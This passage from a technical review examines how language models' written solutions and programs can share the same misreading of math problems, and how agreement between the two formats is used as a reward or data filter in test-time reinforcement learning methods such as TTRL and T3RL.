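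Human reviewers also miss errors. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), most human reviewers considered 47 of 59 Lean translations faithful. A later check found that one of the 47 added an assumption about infinite sums that was not in the original. Two of the three reviewers and both language-model judges had accepted that translation.

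## When both formats misread the question in the same way

Neither an interpreter nor a formal solver can reliably catch a misreading. Saparkhan and colleagues published eight questions on which the first written solution and the first program gave the same wrong answer. They conclude that in such cases the solution and the program are generally based on the same misunderstanding of the problem, and that the reasoning and computation that follow from it are sound.

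### Three wrong agreements

In the first example, Carlos pays $90 to plant a lemon tree. Every year it bears seven lemons, which he sells for $1.50 each, and its upkeep costs him $3. How many years will it take before he starts earning money? GPT-4o's written solution worked out a yearly profit of $7.50, divided 90 by 7.5 and answered 12. Its program took another route and added up the profits year by year, roughly like this:

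```
earned = 0
years = 0
while earned < 90:
    years = years + 1
    earned = earned + 7.5
print(years)
```

The program also gives 12. The official answer is 13, because after twelve years Carlos has only got his $90 back. The program would have printed 13 with `<=` in place of `<`. Although division and a loop are different methods, both calculate when Carlos breaks even here, and the question is about when he starts to make money.

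The second example resembles Ana's. A company pays $600 a month, and employees who have stayed for five years get a raise of 10% of their initial salary every year. Sylvie has just completed five years, and the task is to find her annual salary after three more. GPT-4o gave her only one raise in both formats. The written solution raised her monthly pay to $660 and multiplied it by twelve, while the program multiplied her annual pay of $7,200 by 1.1. Both gave $7,920. In a comment in the program, GPT-4o wrote that the salary stays the same afterwards. The official answer is $9,360, which includes three raises of $720. The wording is easy to misread. Saparkhan and colleagues explain the official answer as 7,200 × 1.1³, but that equals $9,583.20 because it calculates each raise from the latest salary instead of the initial one.

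The third example is a bus timetable. Sharon boards downtown at 11:45, the last of three departures, and wants to know when she will reach the art museum. The museum's row lists 12:15, 1:00 and 1:30, so her bus arrives at 1:30. Qwen3-Coder took the first time in the row and answered 12:15 in both formats. Its program consisted of comments and a line that stored "12:15 P.M." as the answer, so the interpreter had nothing to compute. A program that actually used the table would have avoided the error:

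```
downtown = ["10:30", "11:15", "11:45"]
museum   = ["12:15", "1:00", "1:30"]
print(museum[downtown.index("11:45")])
```

This code finds the position of 11:45 in the first list and prints the time at the same position in the second, which is 1:30. The prompt for questions about tables did not require the program to define its inputs first.

The other five cases are:

| Question | Model | Both formats | Official answer | Error |
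|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals killed on a two-day hunt | GPT-3.5 | 82 | 73 | Triples the first day's cougars instead of the second day's |
| Offer for a stamp in 12 years | Qwen3-Coder | $20 | $40 | Starts from the price paid three years ago instead of today's offer |
| Chance of landing on "desert" and "tent" | Mistral-Large | 13/50 | 3/10 | Treats a table of joint results as two independent spins |
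| Boys in a school's third class | GPT-3.5 | 3 | 17 | Gives the number of girls |
| Remainder of a 30-digit number divided by 36 | GPT-4o | 34 | 25 | Uses the sum of the digits to find the remainder for 4 |

The last two errors are better described as slips than as misreadings. GPT-4o understood the question about the 30-digit number but applied a rule that works for division by 9, not by 4. GPT-3.5 correctly found that three girls were left for the third class and then called them boys. So a written answer and a program can also contain the same slip, particularly when the model has learned a false rule. Since the group picked the eight cases as samples, the six misreadings and two slips don't show how often each kind of error leads the two formats to agree on a wrong answer.

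In seven of the eight cases, the vote over 40 samples gave the same wrong answer as the first pair. The exception is Sylvie's salary, where the vote reached $9,360, so GPT-4o must have read that question correctly in many of its other attempts. Saparkhan and colleagues conclude that voting mostly removes random errors, such as those in arithmetic, and does little against errors of interpretation.

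### How common misreadings are

Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give the most detailed recent count in *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*. They examined by hand 583 wrong answers that Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 Meta model, gave on the 5,000 test problems of MATH. They recorded 185 errors in understanding the problem, equal to 32% of the number of wrong answers, although some problems had more than one error. The model misread a figure or table, which it received as text, in 69 cases. It ignored a condition in 53 cases, added one that wasn't there in 31, and misinterpreted one in 32.

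Logic errors were the most common, at 230, and often involved applying a theorem whose requirements the problem did not meet. There were 135 errors in calculation and algebra. In another 37 cases, the model reached the right result but wrote a different final answer. A separately written program would probably expose many of the calculation and copying errors.

The 185 misreadings make up 3.7% of the 5,000 problems. Only misreadings that recur in code limit the check's accuracy, so the limit was probably above 96% for this model on these problems, much better than the 90% in the earlier example. The limit would be lower for a weaker model or for more confusingly worded questions.

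Other studies report very different shares, partly because they define misreading differently. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (2025) attributes only 1.55% of almost 19,000 errors to misinterpreting the problem and 34.5% to calculation. But a language model helped assign the labels, people reviewed only 50 of them, and 54.7% of the errors went into a broad category called mathematical reasoning. A reviewer who saw Ana's single raise as faulty reasoning could easily put it in that category. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) checked GPT-4's solutions to 100 difficult exam problems and found one misunderstood question among 80 flawed solutions. In another 15, GPT-4 recalled the right concepts but turned them into the wrong equations, and some of those errors may also have come from misreading the question.

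How often errors come from misunderstanding also depends on the difficulty of the problems. Grade-school problems need little mathematics, so a model that fails on them has often misunderstood something. *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) identifies misunderstanding as GPT-3.5's main type of error on a sample of 300 GSM8K problems. Undergraduate mathematics requires much more calculation, and *UGMathBench* (2025) lists calculation errors as the largest group for OpenAI's o1-mini. *DeduCE* (2025) found that altering familiar problems can also make calculation errors more prominent. In that study, misunderstandings appeared in unrealistic settings, such as a week of 97 days, where a model may assume the usual seven.

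As models make fewer slips, misreadings make up a larger share of the remaining errors, even if they don't become more common. Suppose a model gets 60 questions wrong through slips and 40 through misreadings. If its successor makes only 15 of those slips but all 40 misreadings, misreadings rise from 40% to 73% of its errors. The filter by Toh and colleagues also raised the share of misreadings by removing calculation errors.

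More capable models may misread questions less often, however. *Scheherazade* (2024) tested models on chains of linked problems. GPT-4o's errors were mostly misunderstandings, while those of the more capable o1-preview were more varied. One explanation in the paper is that o1-preview understood the complicated questions and so got far enough to make other mistakes. None of these studies applied the same definitions to several generations of models, so they can't show whether misreadings have become a larger share of errors since 2023.

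### Changing the numbers or the wording

Another way to study misreadings is to change a question slightly and see whether the model still solves it. The GSM-Symbolic benchmark takes 100 questions from GSM8K and makes 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, drew 1,000 of these variants and compared them with their originals. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered each question in words, with a single program, and with a series of short programs, seeing each one's output before writing the next.

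| Method | Originals correct | Variants correct | Right on original, wrong on variant | Wrong on original, right on variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written solution | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| Single program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
| Series of programs | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

Kutakh had expected single programs to lose the least accuracy from the changes, but they lost slightly more than written solutions. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.096). The 1,000 variants also come from only 100 original questions, so one difficult question can strongly affect the result. A question about corn and cannoli appeared 11 times. Both program methods failed on nine of its variants, and the written solutions failed on two. That question could explain all the difference between written solutions and the series of programs in the fourth column, and about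 half the difference for single programs.

The model sometimes read the same question one way in its written solution and another way in its program. Allan buys 60 cannoli and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis", where "the number of cannolis" could mean the cannoli he has just bought or all the cannoli he now owns. Comparing the two answers would have revealed a disagreement on at least seven of the 11 variants. In another question, about a man who writes to pen pals, the series of programs gave six hours instead of three every time the original version came up, while the other two methods were always right.

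Small losses on GSM-Symbolic can have several causes. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the original test with 20 open models and found a significant change in accuracy for only eight. The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals, and once they allowed for this, half of the eight effects were no longer significant. They then tested the eight models with four other prompts, two for answers in words and two for code. Five of the models showed no significant effect with any of these prompts, although a small effect can remain without being significant.

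Program solutions did better in the experiments of Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026), in *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*. They changed only the numbers, so the same program should solve every version of a question once it has the new inputs. On GSM8K, accuracy fell for all six models in both formats, but less for programs:

| Model | Drop with written solutions (points) | Drop with programs (points) |
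|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 17.3 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.7 | 14.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 23.2 | 19.8 |

Qwen3 8B's accuracy dropped less with programs than in words, but it was less accurate with programs both before and after the change. On the original questions, it solved 70.0% with programs and 93.7% in words. The results fit the idea that code helps with arithmetic but not with reading. Kutakh cites an earlier benchmark, GSM-Plus, in which program methods lost less accuracy than written solutions when the numbers changed, but more when irrelevant information was added to the question.

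The group then trained two of the models further on correct programs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of GSM8K questions on which it solved the original but failed at least one altered version fell from 431 to about 212. The number on which it failed the original but solved an altered version fell from 167 to 87. The model had become more consistent, but the drop in accuracy between originals and altered versions barely changed. The group inspected 20 consistent failures, and in some of them the model repeated a single error in every version. Its program accuracy also rose by about five points on both the originals and the altered questions, so Zhou and colleagues are somewhat too gloomy when they write that models "learn to fail the same way". Still, the repeated errors mean that, as with MathPrompter, testing a program with new numbers does not protect against a stable misreading.

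Changes in wording can also cause misreadings. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes questions that most models solve in some versions and fail in others. Mixed references to cents and dollars could lead a model to treat $1,200 as $12. In a question about laying a table, models counted spoons that the cook had already used. Average accuracy fell by 3.6% for GPT models, 4.3% for Gemini models and 4.8% for Llama models. Models trained specifically for reasoning also lost accuracy.

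### Whether words and code start from one reading

All these experiments record the model's answers, not what happens inside it, so they are only indirect evidence that both formats come from the same reading of the question. If both answers give Ana a single raise, the model may have settled on that reading before it began to answer, or it may have made the same mistake twice while writing.

If the question comes first in the prompt and the request for words or code comes last, the model's internal processing of the question is the same in both conversations, because what the usual language models compute for each word depends only on that word and the text before it. If the instructions come first, as they do in the prompts of Saparkhan and colleagues, the processing can differ. But even identical processing would not prove that both answers use the same reading, since the model's interpretation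 of "every year" might form only when it writes the second year's salary.

The training experiment is evidence against the two formats fully sharing a reading of the question. The number of questions that Llama 3.1 8B solved in the original but not in every altered version fell by half for programs, but only from 611 to about 585 for written solutions. If the training had improved an understanding of the problem that both formats use, the written solutions should have improved more. However, the model may have learned only to write better programs, without reading the questions any differently. Together with the corn and pen-pal questions, the result suggests that readings in words and code overlap but are not identical. The size of the overlap has not been measured. Measuring it would require recording both formats' readings of the same questions and counting how often a misreading in one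 recurs in the other.

### Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys

Sometimes both formats give the same answer and it is marked wrong, even though the model read the question sensibly. The lemon tree question is arguably an example. After twelve years Carlos has his money back and everything he earns from then on is profit, so it is fair to say that twelve years pass before he starts earning. The question about "desert" and "tent" is also debatable. It describes spins of two separate wheels, which people would normally treat as independent, but the official answer uses the share of contestants who got both results. When a question has two reasonable readings, agreement shows that the model used the same one in both formats, but not whether the asker meant that one. The ambiguous items among LINC's joint failures raise the same problem.

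If a question leaves out necessary information, no answer is correct, but the two formats can still agree. Suppose the question stated that Ana gets a $2,000 raise with each promotion, but not how often she is promoted. The model might assume a yearly promotion in both formats and get $126,000 each time. *UGMathBench* examined 300 versions of problems, choosing problems that o1-mini had failed in at least one version. Of these 300 versions, 19 were faulty, some because they used variables defined only in an earlier problem. The estimated share of faulty versions in the whole benchmark is 2.7%.

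Answer keys contain errors too. Kutakh reports a question on which all three methods always gave about $162 while the key has $342, and both answers are wrong. Pat wants to fill a flower bed 111 feet long with plants that are one foot wide, leaving 1.5 feet between them. She already has 17 plants, and each new one costs $6. 45 plants and the 44 gaps between them fill the bed exactly, so Pat needs 28 more plants, for $168. The key's figure comes from dividing 111 by 1.5, which ignores the width of the plants. The model most likely divided 111 by 2.5, which gives 44 whole plants, and so missed one plant at the end of the row. Kutakh first takes the result as a sign that the model misunderstood the problem, but also suggests giving such questions to people in case the data set is at fault.

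Such errors matter most when a model is nearly perfect. Haiku's written solutions were wrong on only 21 of the 1,000 original questions. Each original appears about ten times in that set, so the flower bed question alone could account for about half of the failures. Llama 3.3 made so many real mistakes that, in the count by Yoshida and colleagues, the key was wrong or the model's answer was acceptable in just 15 of 583 cases. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the altered GSM8K questions in their tests and 17% of the altered MATH questions have wrong labels, so a perfect solver would appear to lose about 8 points on GSM8K and 17 on MATH. They write that removing the bad labels changes the measured drops only modestly, which is surprising given these error rates.

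Anyone estimating how often two formats share a misreading should check by hand the cases where both give the same answer and it is marked wrong. Otherwise, incorrect answer keys and ambiguous questions will make shared misreadings appear more common than they are.

### Making the readings differ

The simplest remedy is to have the model restate the question before solving it. The prompt in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, which makes the model first work out what the problem means, reduced all types of error for GPT-3.5, including misunderstandings. Yoshida and colleagues tried a prompt that has the model check, among other things, whether it has extracted every condition and whether it has assumed anything the problem doesn't state. This prompt significantly improved accuracy on mathematical data sets for models from three families. However, these experiments measured the accuracy of answers,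 not how often the written answer and the program still misread the question in the same way.

For an agreement check, the model should restate the question separately for each format. If software gives both formats the same restatement and it says that Ana gets one raise, the two answers will almost certainly match at $124,000. Separate restatements might differ, and software or a person could compare them before any solving begins. The comparison would be easier if each restatement listed the given facts and the quantity to find, as in a prompt by Długosz and colleagues. Separate restatements won't help if the model misreads a sentence the same way every time.

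Rewording the question for one of the formats goes a little further, because it changes the text that triggers the misreading. *GSM-SEM* found that models often solved one version of a question and failed another, which suggests that rewording could work. But the new wording has to come from someone who understood the original. If the model that misread Ana's raise also writes the paraphrase, it may drop the word "every".

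If a different model writes the program, it may not misread the question in the same way. The comparison by Yang and colleagues favours models from different families, but it doesn't separate misreadings from slips. Suppose the second model repeats only half of the first model's misreadings. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, 50 misread questions would then pass the check instead of 100, and about 92% of the agreed answers would be right instead of 86%, if nothing else changed. This remedy also has limits, since some versions of questions in *GSM-SEM* misled most of the models tested. The prompt by Yoshida and colleagues was based on Llama's mistakes but also helped other families, which they take as a sign that models of similar size make similar mistakes. This is weak evidence, because advice to check the conditions might help almost any model.

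Translating the program back into words would make a misreading easier to see. A faithful description of the faulty program for Ana would be "She earns her starting salary in the first year and $2,000 more in each of the two later years." Someone who compares this with the question may notice that the second raise is missing. A model that has already misread the question could well approve the description, so the result depends on who makes the comparison. The automatic round-trip checks in *FOL-Proof* were far too strict to replace a human reader.

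When the question is ambiguous or incomplete, only the person who asked it can supply what is missing. A system could ask Carlos whether he wants to know when he recovers his $90 or when he first has more than that. A disagreement between the formats is an obvious reason to ask. To catch misreadings that both formats share, the system would also have to look for other readings of questions on which its answers match. This takes extra computation and sometimes leads to an unnecessary question to the user. None of the studies above measured how many wrong agreements it would prevent.

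## Using agreement as a reward in training without labels

Training a model on questions without an answer key requires a way to choose which solutions to reward. The usual method is to take a vote among the model's own answers. Several research groups have tried to improve this choice by running code.

### Rewarding the majority answer

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's solutions for matching the majority answer. The model trains on the questions it will later be tested on, without seeing the correct answers. For each question, it writes 64 solutions for the vote and trains on 32 of them.

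This training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On the three competition sets, a single answer from the trained model was more accurate than a majority vote by the original model, even though such votes had supplied the first pseudo-labels.

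At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of those pseudo-labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were the same as an answer key would have given. When a pseudo-label is wrong, every wrong answer that differs from it still gets the correct reward of 0. Most wrong answers did differ from the pseudo-label, because the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of the model's answers before training.

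The figure of 92% is less reassuring than it looks because most rewards can be correct even when the pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose 11 of 64 solutions to Ana's question assume she gets only one raise and end in $124,000, six end in the correct $126,000, and the other 47 are scattered over other wrong answers. The most common answer, $124,000, becomes the pseudo-label. The 47 scattered answers correctly get a reward of 0, so 73% of the rewards are correct, even though the 11 solutions that get a 1 are wrong and the six correct solutions get a 0.

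How strongly a reward changes the model depends on the other rewards for the same question. Zuo and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which converts each reward r into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all 64 solutions are used, each of the 11 that end in $124,000 has an advantage of +2.2. Each of the others has −0.46, so the update penalizes the six correct solutions as much as any random error. If 40 solutions had ended in $124,000, each would have had an advantage of only +0.8. A wrong answer that wins the vote with a small share of the solutions is therefore reinforced more strongly per solution than one that wins with a large share.

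*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a vote can pick the wrong answer. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, or it may be right but lose by chance in a limited sample. Drawing more solutions helps only in the second case. If the most probable answer is wrong because of a slip, running code may reveal the slip.

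*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote keeps only the winning answer, so the pseudo-label is the same whether $124,000 wins with 11 votes or 60.

### Giving checked solutions extra votes

Liao and colleagues kept this training procedure but changed the vote. Their method, T3RL, works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
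2. A second model, the checker, reads the question and each solution and writes a short Python program.
3. An interpreter runs the program. The solution passes if the program's output equals the solution's final answer.
4. A solution that passes gets w votes, and every other solution gets one.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.
6. The software trains the model on 32 of the solutions and rewards those that end in the pseudo-label.

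If vᵢ is 1 for a solution that passes and 0 for one that fails, the pseudo-label is

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{64} \big(1 + (w-1)\,v_i\big)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

With w = 1, this is the ordinary majority vote.

Suppose we take a vote among ten solutions to Ana's question. Six contain the same addition error and end in $116,000, three end in $126,000, and one ends in $136,000 because of a different addition error. For five of the six solutions that end in $116,000, the checker's program prints 126000, so they fail. For the sixth, the checker just prints the answer it was given, so that solution passes. Two of the three correct solutions pass, and the third fails because its translation is broken.

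| Final answer | Solutions | Passed | Votes, w = 1 | Votes, w = 2 | Votes, w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $116,000 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| $126,000 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| $136,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With w = 5, the correct answer wins by 11 votes to 10. Any weight above 4 would be enough. All three solutions that end in $126,000 now get the reward, including the one that failed the check, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

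If the six wrong solutions had instead misread the raise and arrived at $124,000, faithful translations would have confirmed all six. That wrong answer would have received 30 votes, and the correct answer at most 15.

### Fifteen wins out of fifteen

Liao and colleagues compared T3RL with ordinary test-time reinforcement learning on five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. AMC, the third benchmark, is an easier competition than AIME. The ± values are standard deviations over repeated runs.

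| Model | AIME 2024, majority | AIME 2024, T3RL | AMC, majority | AMC, T3RL | MATH-500, majority | MATH-500, T3RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 ± 2.1 | 20.8 ± 1.6 | 48.9 ± 1.6 | 50.9 ± 2.7 | 73.0 ± 3.8 | 74.6 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 ± 1.2 | 4.1 ± 1.2 | 28.6 ± 4.5 | 30.7 ± 3.7 | 63.2 ± 3.5 | 65.0 ± 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 ± 1.9 | 40.0 ± 1.6 | 71.7 ± 3.0 | 74.2 ± 2.8 | 88.4 ± 1.4 | 89.5 ± 1.4 |
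| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 8.3 ± 2.4 | 16.9 ± 1.6 | 19.9 ± 0.9 | 40.0 ± 1.6 | 42.2 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 ± 3.8 | 17.1 ± 1.2 | 31.3 ± 4.0 | 34.2 ± 2.7 | 61.6 ± 5.1 | 63.3 ± 3.3 |

T3RL scored higher in all 15 comparisons. Most of the gains are small, and in 11 cases the gain is smaller than the larger of the two standard deviations. The biggest gain, from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, amounts to only one and a half problems, because the test has 30.

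That comparison isn't entirely fair, either. Liao and colleagues reused published results for majority voting where they could, and their majority-voting averages for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B match those reported by Zuo and colleagues. But Zuo and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math at a temperature of 1.0 and allowed 3,072 tokens, while T3RL used 0.6 and 2,560. Some of the five points may come from these settings. For the other three models, Liao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, and T3RL still scored higher in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The check therefore probably helps small models a little, but how much it would help a large model is unknown.

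Both methods train on the test questions, so a model might learn only the answers to those questions. To check for this, the group trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each of the three benchmarks and tested it on all of them. T3RL was better in all nine combinations, by 3.0 points on average, so at least part of what the model learned carries over to other questions.

On average, the extra votes changed the pseudo-label for 5.4% of AIME questions, 10.75% of AMC questions and 12.87% of MATH-500 questions. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the gain was largest on AIME, where the pseudo-label changed least often, possibly because a corrected label helps more on hard questions, where few labels are correct to begin with, or because the settings differed.

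### Which parts of the check matter

To measure how much running the code contributes, Liao and colleagues had the checker judge the solutions without an interpreter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then reached 18.3% on AIME with a 1.5-billion-parameter checker and 20.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. With the interpreter, it reached 20.8% and 21.7%. Running the code therefore added 2.5 and 1.7 points, less than one problem out of 30 in each case. A large part of the improvement over majority voting came from having another model judge the solutions, even without running code.

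This raises the question of whether a model can check itself. The standard checker was a separate coding model from the Qwen family.

| Model in training | Majority vote | Checks itself | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% | 39.8% | 40.0% |

Liao and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the checking and not from the other model's knowledge. That fits the results for the Llama model and Qwen3-4B, which did almost as well when they checked themselves. The separate checker also can't have supplied many answers, since it solves only 1.7% of AIME problems on its own. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained only 0.9 points by checking itself, and 4.1 more with the separate checker. This may be because a model trained mainly on mathematics writes poor code, or because the separate checker makes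 different mistakes from the model it checks. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

The checker was not very accurate. It judged 73.2% of the solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B correctly. Failing every solution would have been right about 79% of the time, because only about 21% of them were correct. The check is still useful because correct solutions passed more than twice as often as wrong ones. Across the three models in the table above, the checker judged 73% to 75% of solutions correctly and passed 41% to 59% of the correct ones.

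Giving extra votes to solutions that pass worked better than discarding those that fail, because correct solutions can fail when a problem is hard to turn into code. Suppose 40 of 64 solutions to a geometry problem are correct but fail, while three solutions that share a wrong answer pass. A strict filter would choose the wrong answer. With w = 5, each passing solution counts as five votes, so the correct answer wins by 40 votes to 15. In the experiments, w = 5 gave the best results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, w = 10 was about as good, and w = 2 was within 0.4 points of the best.

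Even extra votes lower accuracy if the checker is too weak. When a 0.5-billion-parameter model checked a model of the same size, average accuracy over the three benchmarks was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain majority voting. This checker often just printed the answer it had been given.

Liao and colleagues also tried letting the model use the interpreter during training and taking a majority vote over the results. The resulting model was worse than one trained with ordinary majority voting. They attribute this to the votes mixing errors in reasoning with errors in writing and running code. This method also removes the comparison between formats.

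The check takes extra computation, but it reduces the number of solutions needed. With 16 checked solutions per question, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 20.0% on AIME and used 60% fewer tokens in training than majority voting with 64 solutions. The same kind of check also works without training. A vote over 16 solutions with a code check matched the trained model's 20.8% on AIME but used 59 times as many tokens per question. On MATH-500, the trained model scored 74.6% and the vote scored 65.5%.

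### Logic puzzles checked by Z3

The largest gain came from a test with a formal solver. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and B are of different kinds. The checker writes "true" for a knight and "false" for a knave, and turns the two statements into formulas:

```
A = not B
B = (A and B are different)
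```

Z3 finds the only solution, in which A is a knave and B a knight, and the software compares it with the written answer. On puzzles not used in training, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 52.1% before training, 48.6% after training with majority votes, and 78.5% after training with T3RL. The standard deviations are 1.1 to 1.3 points, so these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

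Majority voting made the model worse in this test, while the solver made it much better. But the puzzles suit a solver unusually well. They have only two characters and a few fixed kinds of statement, so there is little to misread, and Z3 can solve a puzzle completely if the formulas state it correctly. The written solution then adds almost nothing to the check, and the reward is nearly the same as a reward from an answer key. FOLIO would be a harder test because it uses everyday English.

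### Checking only when the vote is split

A check is most useful when the vote is split. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) had a model judge its own candidate answers without running code. When the vote was badly split, choosing the pseudo-label this way was up to about five points more accurate than taking the majority answer. The advantage was close to zero at medium agreement and disappeared when nearly all solutions agreed.

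The training method TTRL-CoCoV treats questions differently depending on how much the model's answers agree. When the vote is split, the model checks the leading candidates, and if none passes, the software skips the question. At medium agreement, the software uses the majority answer as the pseudo-label without a check. At high agreement, it uses the majority answer both as the pseudo-label and to train the model's checking ability. Over six benchmarks, single answers were 9.8 points more accurate on average than with ordinary majority voting. Part of that gain may come from another change, a small bonus for correct-looking solutions of unusual length, meant to keep the solutions varied.

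This design makes sense if answers with high agreement are right, which they usually were in the experiments. But agreement is also high when the model misreads a problem the same way in nearly every attempt. For example, if almost all solutions gave Ana a single raise, the method would accept $124,000 as the answer and then train the model to approve it when checking.

### Rewarding a direct match

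The software could also skip the vote and reward any written solution whose answer matches that of a separately written program. In the earlier example with 1,000 questions and no shared misreadings, it would reward 560 correct written solutions and six wrong ones. It would fail to reward another 240 correct solutions because their programs were wrong, so most of its errors would be missing rewards. With shared misreadings on 100 questions, it would reward about 102 wrong solutions, 100 of them because of the misreadings.

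*Loong* (Huang, Rishabh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reward of this kind for fields such as chemistry, finance and logic, which have few questions with reliable answers. One model invents a question together with a program that answers it, and an interpreter runs the program. A model in training then answers the question in words and gets a reward if the two answers match. The paper provides 8,729 human-checked examples and software that lets a model generate new questions from them. It describes large-scale training with this reward as a future step.

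The medical programs written for that collection give an idea of how reliable programs are as labels. GPT-4.1 wrote them for 1,192 questions with known answers, using a ready-made package of medical calculators. Of these, 1,117 ran without an error, but only 916 gave the known answer. So about 18% of the programs that ran would have supplied a wrong label, or fewer if some were marked wrong only because the software compared the answers too strictly or the known answer was wrong.

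When one model writes both the question and the program, the program can also fail to match the question. Suppose the question gives Ana a raise every year, but the program adds only one. The model then gets no reward for reading the question correctly, but is rewarded if it misreads the question as giving her a single raise.

*Parrot* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards programs and written solutions together, but checks them against an answer key. The model lists the important information in the question, writes a program, then turns the program and its intermediate results into a written solution. It gets the full reward of 1 only if both final answers are correct. The reward is slightly lower if the program is correct but the written solution gives no answer, and very small if the program prints a wrong number. For Llama 2 7B, this raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from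 43.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 57.2% for written solutions, and from 60.1% to 62.4% for programs.

This design needs the answer key because the written solution follows the program, so the two would nearly always agree, and a reward for agreement alone would be a poor measure of correctness. Jin and colleagues also used GPT-4 to help classify the errors of two older Llama models. About half the errors in written solutions were calculation errors, while a quarter of those in programs came from wrongly defined variables. The models misunderstood problems in both formats, though less often in programs.

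### Letting each format label the other

Majority-vote methods reward a wrong answer whenever it is the most common one. Two groups of solutions could avoid this by supplying each other's pseudo-labels. *Co-rewarding* (2025) rewords each question and uses the majority answer to each version as the pseudo-label for solutions to the other. This typically gave better results than majority voting on the original questions, the reworded ones, or both sets together. The last comparison shows that the benefit didn't come simply from having more questions.

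*DE-Venus* (2026), which builds the same exchange into a larger training system, points out that the labels still depend on the quality and variety of the model's answers. Yang and colleagues go further and let separately trained models supply each other's labels through their votes. They cite earlier co-training research that found that two very similar views mostly reinforce each other's errors.

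Written solutions and programs could exchange labels in the same way. A brief search of the literature found no experiment in which separately written programs and written solutions do this, though one may exist. The rules would be simple. If W is the majority answer among the written solutions and P the majority answer among the programs, then

$$r_{\text{written}} = \mathbb{1}(a = P), \qquad r_{\text{program}} = \mathbb{1}(b = W)$$

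where a is the answer of one written solution and b that of one program.

Suppose most written solutions to Ana's question contain the same addition error and end in $116,000, while most programs print 126000. The written solutions that end in $126,000 get the reward, although they are in the minority. A majority vote among written solutions alone would have rewarded the ones with the error instead. The programs get a reward only if they print 116000. If none does, their rewards and advantages are all 0, and the programs stay as they are.

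The exchange can also spread an error. If a few programs happen to print 116000, only those programs get a reward. The software could avoid this by skipping all questions on which W and P differ, but it would then miss chances to correct the written solutions. If both majorities are $124,000 because of the same misreading, neither rule helps, and solutions in both formats get a reward for the mistake.

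### Filtering the training data

Agreement can also serve as a filter before training. The software collects written solutions, keeps those whose answers match a program's, and trains the model to imitate them. Unlike a reward, the filter has to run only once, and people can inspect the kept solutions before training on them. Jin and colleagues added solutions to their training data in a similar way, but kept a program and its written solution only if both matched the answer key.

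Filtering without an answer key changes both how many errors are in the data and which kinds. In the example with shared misreadings, the filter removes nearly all the slips but none of the misreadings, whose share of the data rises from 10% to about 14%. The model then trains on solutions with fewer errors, but nearly all of those errors teach it to misread.

Filtering by agreement also removes more hard questions than easy ones, because written and computed answers agree less often on hard questions. The remaining data may therefore contain few of the questions that would improve the model most.

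### Code Consistency Preference Optimization

Tan, Mo and Zhang (2026), in *Code Consistency Preference Optimization*, use code to check single steps of a solution instead of its final answer. Software splits a solution into steps, translates them into code and runs them. It also records which steps depend on which. A step's score then combines its own consistency score, s, with the scores of the steps it depends on:

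$$\text{score} = (1-\beta)\,s + \beta \cdot \text{harmonic mean of the earlier scores}$$

The harmonic mean is an average that low values pull down strongly. With β = 0.7, which gave the best results, a step with s = 1 that depends on steps with scores of 1 and 0.2 gets a score of 0.53. If Ana's third salary is wrong, a correct addition that uses it should therefore get a low score. The software drops steps with low scores.

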